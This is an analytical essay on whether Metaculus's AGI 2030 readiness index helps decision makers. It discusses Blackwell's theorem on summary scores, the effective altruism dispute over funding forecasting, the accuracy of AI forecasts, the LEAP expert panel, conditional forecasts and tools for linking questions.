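The AI Safety Index does not assess whether governments are ready. FLI campaigns for tighter control of AI, so critics can object to its choice of domains, as they do to the choice of questions in a forecast index. In the overall ranking, strong results in some domains can also offset weak ones in others. The panel ranked Anthropic first but criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Minab,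 Iran. According to Krishan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used and that a human had kept the final decision. None of the five known questions in the readiness index concerns military use.

The two measures are most useful together. If the readiness score rose over the next three years while the companies' grades fell, the most likely explanation would be that legislators were passing the laws the workshop had asked for, but developers were committing to less that those laws could enforce.

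## Whether the score helps decision makers

An imperfect measure of readiness could still be useful if it led to a better decision. Metaculus shows the component forecasts on the same page as the score, so the score has to give decision makers something they can't get as easily from the forecasts.

### What a summary can add

The score adds nothing for an ideal reader with unlimited time and no trouble doing the arithmetic. Anyone who has the forecasts and the weights can calculate the score, but nobody can recover the forecasts from the score. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that if one report is only a processed version of another, with no new facts about the world, nobody can make better decisions on average from the processed version than from the original. His result applies to any decision, whatever the decision maker wants.

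The score can be less useful than the forecasts behind it when different situations produce the same score. In the four-question example, the score stays at -28 if the forecast for the audit law (A) falls to 7.5% and the one for the incident list (B) rises to 90%. Suppose a foundation considers the original and changed situations equally likely and has money for one project. A campaign for the audit law would bring $10 million of benefits in the original situation but only $2 million in the changed one, where the law is unlikely to pass. An outside evaluation service for AI developers would bring $5 million in either.

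A foundation that sees the forecasts would choose the campaign in the first situation and the service in the second, for an average benefit of $7.5 million. A foundation that sees only the score has to make the same choice both times, and its best choice is the campaign, for an average benefit of $6 million.

Few decisions about AI policy depend only on the final score. When a decision does, the score alone is enough. For example, if a contract paid out in proportion to the final score, a buyer who cared only about the average payout would not need the separate forecasts.

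A score could help readers with limited time by giving them less to read. It saves little time for an index of eight questions, which take a few minutes to read, and more for the democracy index, which has 39. A score also shows a trend as a single line on a graph, although eight small graphs, one for each question, would show more and still fit on a page.

A busy legislator who asks an aide to look at the forecasts only when the score has moved by 10 points would miss the change described above, which leaves the score at -28. An alert for large movements on any question would work better and be just as easy to set up.

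The score could also prompt people to argue and to look for more information. Blackwell's result doesn't rule out this benefit, because it compares what people can do with information they already have. If a legislator sees -28, asks why it is so low and learns that the audit bill is stuck in committee, the score has been useful even though it contained none of that information.

### A legislator and a foundation

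Suppose a legislator sees the example score rise from -28 to +1. One possible cause is the AI accident described earlier, which raised the forecast for the audit law from 30% to 50% and improved the other three forecasts. The law now has an even chance of passing, so the legislator has good reason to spend more time on it.

Another possible cause is that every leading developer has signed a binding contract with outside evaluators. If this cut the chance of a release without outside evaluation (C) from 75% to 2.5% and changed nothing else, the score would also rise to +1. The legislator might then consider the audit law less urgent, or draft a narrower one that makes the existing practice compulsory. The same rise in the score can therefore justify either more or less work on the bill.

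A foundation has even less use for the level of the score, because it needs only the weights and its own estimates of what its grants would achieve. Suppose it adopts the index as its goal and estimates that a $1 million grant would raise the chance of the audit law by 2 percentage points, or the chance of collaboration between all the labs (D) by 5. The first grant would add 1.6 points to the score and the second would add 1, so the foundation should choose the first. The calculation is the same whether the score is -28 or +1, because the score is linear.

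The level of the score could still affect how much the foundation spends on AI rather than on, say, malaria, but only if the foundation believes that each further point matters less as the world becomes better prepared. A linear score treats every point as equally valuable. A low score might also persuade the foundation to pay for emergency planning, but the chance of a very bad outcome matters more for that decision than the average does, and the score doesn't show that chance.

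### The dispute over funding

Much of the money for AI forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) argues that the movement should end this funding. Its author is an experienced forecaster who was ranked first on Manifold for about a year and has made a five-figure sum on Polymarket.

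The essay puts the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. Donors to the Against Malaria Foundation can point to about 200,000 lives saved, and animal campaigners to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, but the essay finds no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. It also argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools. Forecasting is also fun, which makes it easy to believe that correcting a prediction market's estimate from 57% to 53% is useful.

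The essay also criticizes forecasters for starting with a tool and looking for problems it might solve. This criticism applies fairly well to the readiness index. Participants at The Curve asked what they would most like to know about 2030, not what a particular person had to decide. A workshop that began with a legislator's plans for the coming year would probably have produced questions with earlier dates.

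Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in the comments. Rosenberg shared many of the concerns and admitted that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream", but argued that much of that impact is confidential. The institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards and has advised senior US national security officials. Readers can't check how much difference this made, and Rosenberg acknowledged having a job that depends on the answer.

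The reply's public examples are easier to assess. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their disagreement about AI's impact was not about progress on those benchmarks. According to Rosenberg, these findings partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to request proposals for better benchmarks. The funder's public write-up cites the tournament.

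This decision has a public record, although the forecasts were only one influence on it. It depended on detail that an index would have removed. An average of the benchmark forecasts would have shown that participants expected rapid progress, but not that this progress would leave their main disagreement unsettled.

Most of Rosenberg's other public examples are citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and newspapers, or presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. These show that people read the forecasts, but not that anyone acted differently because of them. Rosenberg argues that the fair comparison is with think tanks and with data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows only that the evidence for forecasting's benefits is no worse than the evidence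 for theirs.

Two other commenters on the essay took positions in between. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, said it was advising a UK minister's team on a central piece of policy, but agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, doubted that any important institution could usefully respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. A two-percentage-point difference on the audit law would move the example score by 1.6 points, so the same doubt applies to most weekly changes in an index.

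The same employee had investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed for that investigation saw good forecasts as a side effect. They valued the process more because it made people ask precise questions and discuss their disagreements openly. If they are right, the workshop participants may have gained more from the readiness index than the readers of the score did.

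An earlier comment called Metaculus and INFER, the platforms behind this work, "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". It appeared under *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, which announced the funder's forecasting programme. The commenter allowed that private influence might make up for this, but was sceptical.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, before the essay appeared. A commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The closure only weakly supports the sceptics' case, because the funder still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one on transformative AI. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with other ways of making AI safer, which would be harder than competing with one another.

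### Reasons as well as probabilities

People who try to interest officials and executives in forecasts often find that their audience wants reasons and models more than probabilities. A legislator who sees a 30% forecast for the audit law can't tell from it whether the obstacle is a committee, a floor vote or the president. With only the index score, the legislator can't even tell that the law is the problem.

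A simple model would help more. Suppose the bill has a 75% chance of leaving committee, a 50% chance of then passing both houses and an 80% chance of the president's signature after that. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that it becomes law. The legislator can see that the floor votes are the least likely step, and that raising their chance from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance to 42%. Someone who disagrees with one of the three estimates can change it and recalculate the result.

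Rosenberg accepts much of this complaint, and thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, ideally by several experts who disagree. Such reports often don't exist. Crowd platforms are poorly suited to producing them because, as Rosenberg notes, prediction markets discourage people from sharing their reasoning, since a trader who explains a good argument gives away an advantage.

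AI forecasters make it much easier to give reasons for a forecast. When Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, four main reasons and 212 sources. The reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the country has no routine count of colds, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. Astral Codex Ten reports that a second AI system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. An index author could publish a similar explanation beside each component question with little effort, although an explanation can be convincing without being accurate.

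Even good explanations may not persuade people who dislike the result. Alexander also asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, did not give up hope. He argued that the systems had little track record on such unusual questions, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecast that challenged his worldview.

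A better defence of the campaign is that an unlikely outcome can still be worth pursuing. If the campaign could raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%, and the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, it might be worth far more than a campaign for something likely to happen anyway. Decision makers need to know how much their action would change the probability, which neither a forecast nor an index of forecasts measures.

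### How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The best recent evidence on AI forecasts comes from a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who predicted what would happen in 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with two partners.

| Subject | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
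|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

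The forecasts were good on most benchmarks and much worse on revenue and public concern. The participants also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasts' accuracy.

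A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. The same could happen to any component question that refers to companies' responsible scaling policies. Epoch AI's survey had no questions about laws, so it offers no direct evidence on the forecasts that matter most for the readiness index.

Newer results suggest that forecasters still underestimate how fast AI will improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a large group of experts and superforecasters. The panel predicted the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR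 reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The panel's forecast for mathematics was even less accurate. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. That is about 6% a year at a constant rate. OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

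One early result can't refute a 60% forecast, but the errors on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics are mostly in the same direction. The wording of a question matters too. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires a system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a mathematician working with Claude might not count.

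The effect of this bias on readiness is unclear. If AI improves faster than forecasters expect, legislators will have less time to prepare, but they may also become alarmed sooner.

AI forecasters have a strong recent record, but only over short periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one ranks higher than their median on questions from prediction platforms. New systems appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after only 50 days. The 297 questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* all resolved between January and May 2026, within about five months of the tournament's start.

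The longest test covers a much shorter period than the index's five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so a decision maker would have gained little by listening to only one group.

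Forecasts about laws several years ahead remain almost untested. On Metaculus, 59 forecasters once gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. Unless Congress passes such a law sooner, nobody can score that forecast until 2030, when most of the index's own questions also resolve.

Even the final results will reveal little about the crowd's skill. Suppose forecasters correctly gave each of eight independent events a 30% chance. Four or more of the events would still happen about 19% of the time, so seeing four happen would be only weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Metaculus would need to combine dozens of AI policy questions from across its site to find out whether the crowd is good at forecasting them.

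### The expert panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about once a month, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. In the first three surveys, the participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

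The panel also shows how much people disagree, which the median on a Metaculus question does not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On the Millennium Prize question, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

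This difference matters for decisions. If every forecaster gives the audit law a 30% chance, a legislator can plan around that figure. If a third give it 80% and the rest 5%, the average is still 30%, but the legislator should find out what the first group knows or believes before acting. Forecasters' jobs would do little to explain such a split in LEAP, where computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups.

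Decision makers can also use the LEAP panel's forecasts to question the index's premise. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. That is about 20 years later than the Metaculus median for the first general AI system. Some of the gap comes from LEAP's definition, which requires a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Planning for 2050 rather than 2030 gives a legislator time for pilot schemes and reviews.

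More detail doesn't prevent misreading. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert who expected a 23% share would enter 23%, whether they were fairly confident or almost certain. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it. A score of -28 is at least as easy to misread, since it is neither a probability nor a share.

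### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Rosenberg writes that conditional forecasts of policies often help decision makers most, for example forecasts of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the four-question example, suppose forecasters give a 40% chance of a release without outside evaluation if the audit law passes, and 90% if it doesn't. With a 30% chance that the law passes, this matches the overall forecast of 75% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90%). The conditional forecasts suggest that the law would make a large difference, which the legislator could not learn from the score or the separate forecasts.

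The law may not account for the whole 50-point gap, however. Congress might be more likely to pass the law if developers had already accepted outside evaluation and stopped lobbying against it, and part of the gap would then reflect the developers' change of mind. Alexander considers this problem fatal for conditional prediction markets, because nobody can write resolution rules that isolate the causal effect. He suggests asking AI forecasters directly about cause and effect, although nobody could fully check their answers afterwards.

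An index author could also publish conditional scores. With the figures above and no change to B or D, the example index would score 42 if the law passed and -58 if it didn't. But 80 points of that 100-point difference come from counting the law itself, and only 20 from its link to outside evaluation. A legislator who already supports the law would learn little from the 80 points, and one who opposes it would not accept them as a benefit.

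Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would settle a disagreement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the pilot study mentioned earlier, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed few participants' forecasts, because many already expected them.

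A foundation could act on this result by paying for tests of month-long projects rather than another benchmark of short tasks. Better tests would not resolve the study's other disagreement, which is about extreme effects on society. The experts' median risk estimate for each of four such effects was over 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close that gap. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only 18 participants, but a single score could not have separated the two disagreements.

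### Links between questions

Metaculus has been working on ways to keep the connections between questions that an index drops. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, invited users to mark how questions affect one another. Metaculus gave each participant a bot that forecasts using that person's links, so that a change on one question also changes the forecasts on the questions it affects. Prizes depended on how far each bot outscored a similar bot with no links.

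In the example index, someone could link the audit law to releases without outside evaluation, so that the bot would lower its forecast for such releases if the forecast for the law rose. The contest is a good test because it measures whether the links improve accuracy, whereas nobody can test whether an index's weights are correct. But it used questions from a seasonal tournament, so links that succeed there might not help with AI policy in 2030.

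Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers*, from the same month, presents a prototype that maps forecasts, policies and events by cause and effect. A user starts with a goal and works out what it depends on. This resembles issue decomposition and answers the complaint about tools in search of problems. A legislator could put the audit law at the centre of such a map and see which earlier steps threaten it. But every link is another judgement that could be wrong, and a large map takes much longer to check than eight questions.

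A simpler option is to publish everything question by question. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for the crowd, expert and AI forecasts compared earlier. It includes the AI systems' reasons and keeps resolved and annulled questions visible. Metaculus could build a similar page for the readiness index with little new research, since the index has only eight questions.

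### Whether anyone has used an index

There is no documented case of a government, company or foundation making a decision because of the AGI 2030 Readiness Index or any other forecast index. The benchmark proposals at Coefficient Giving came from separate forecasts. Radiant's early users include Renaissance Philanthropy and a study group at ARIA, a British research funding agency, and Metaculus's consulting clients have used it to study job losses from AI. But they used maps rather than indexes, and the announcement mentions no decision that the maps changed. Alexander took some reassurance from the democracy index, but that was a change of opinion rather than policy.

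This absence is only weak evidence against the index, because the readiness index is less than two years old, the democracy index is younger, and officials rarely explain everything that influenced them. But Metaculus has good reason to publicise a success, so its silence is stronger evidence than it would be if no one were promoting the index.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. One of the researchers who commented on the funding essay is planning one on how forecasts affect decisions. A trial for indexes could ask legislative staff and grantmakers to divide a fixed budget between several AI policies. Some would see only the score, some only the eight forecasts, and some both. If those who saw both made better choices than those who saw only the forecasts, or equally good ones in less time, the score would help real readers despite Blackwell's limit on its value to ideal ones.
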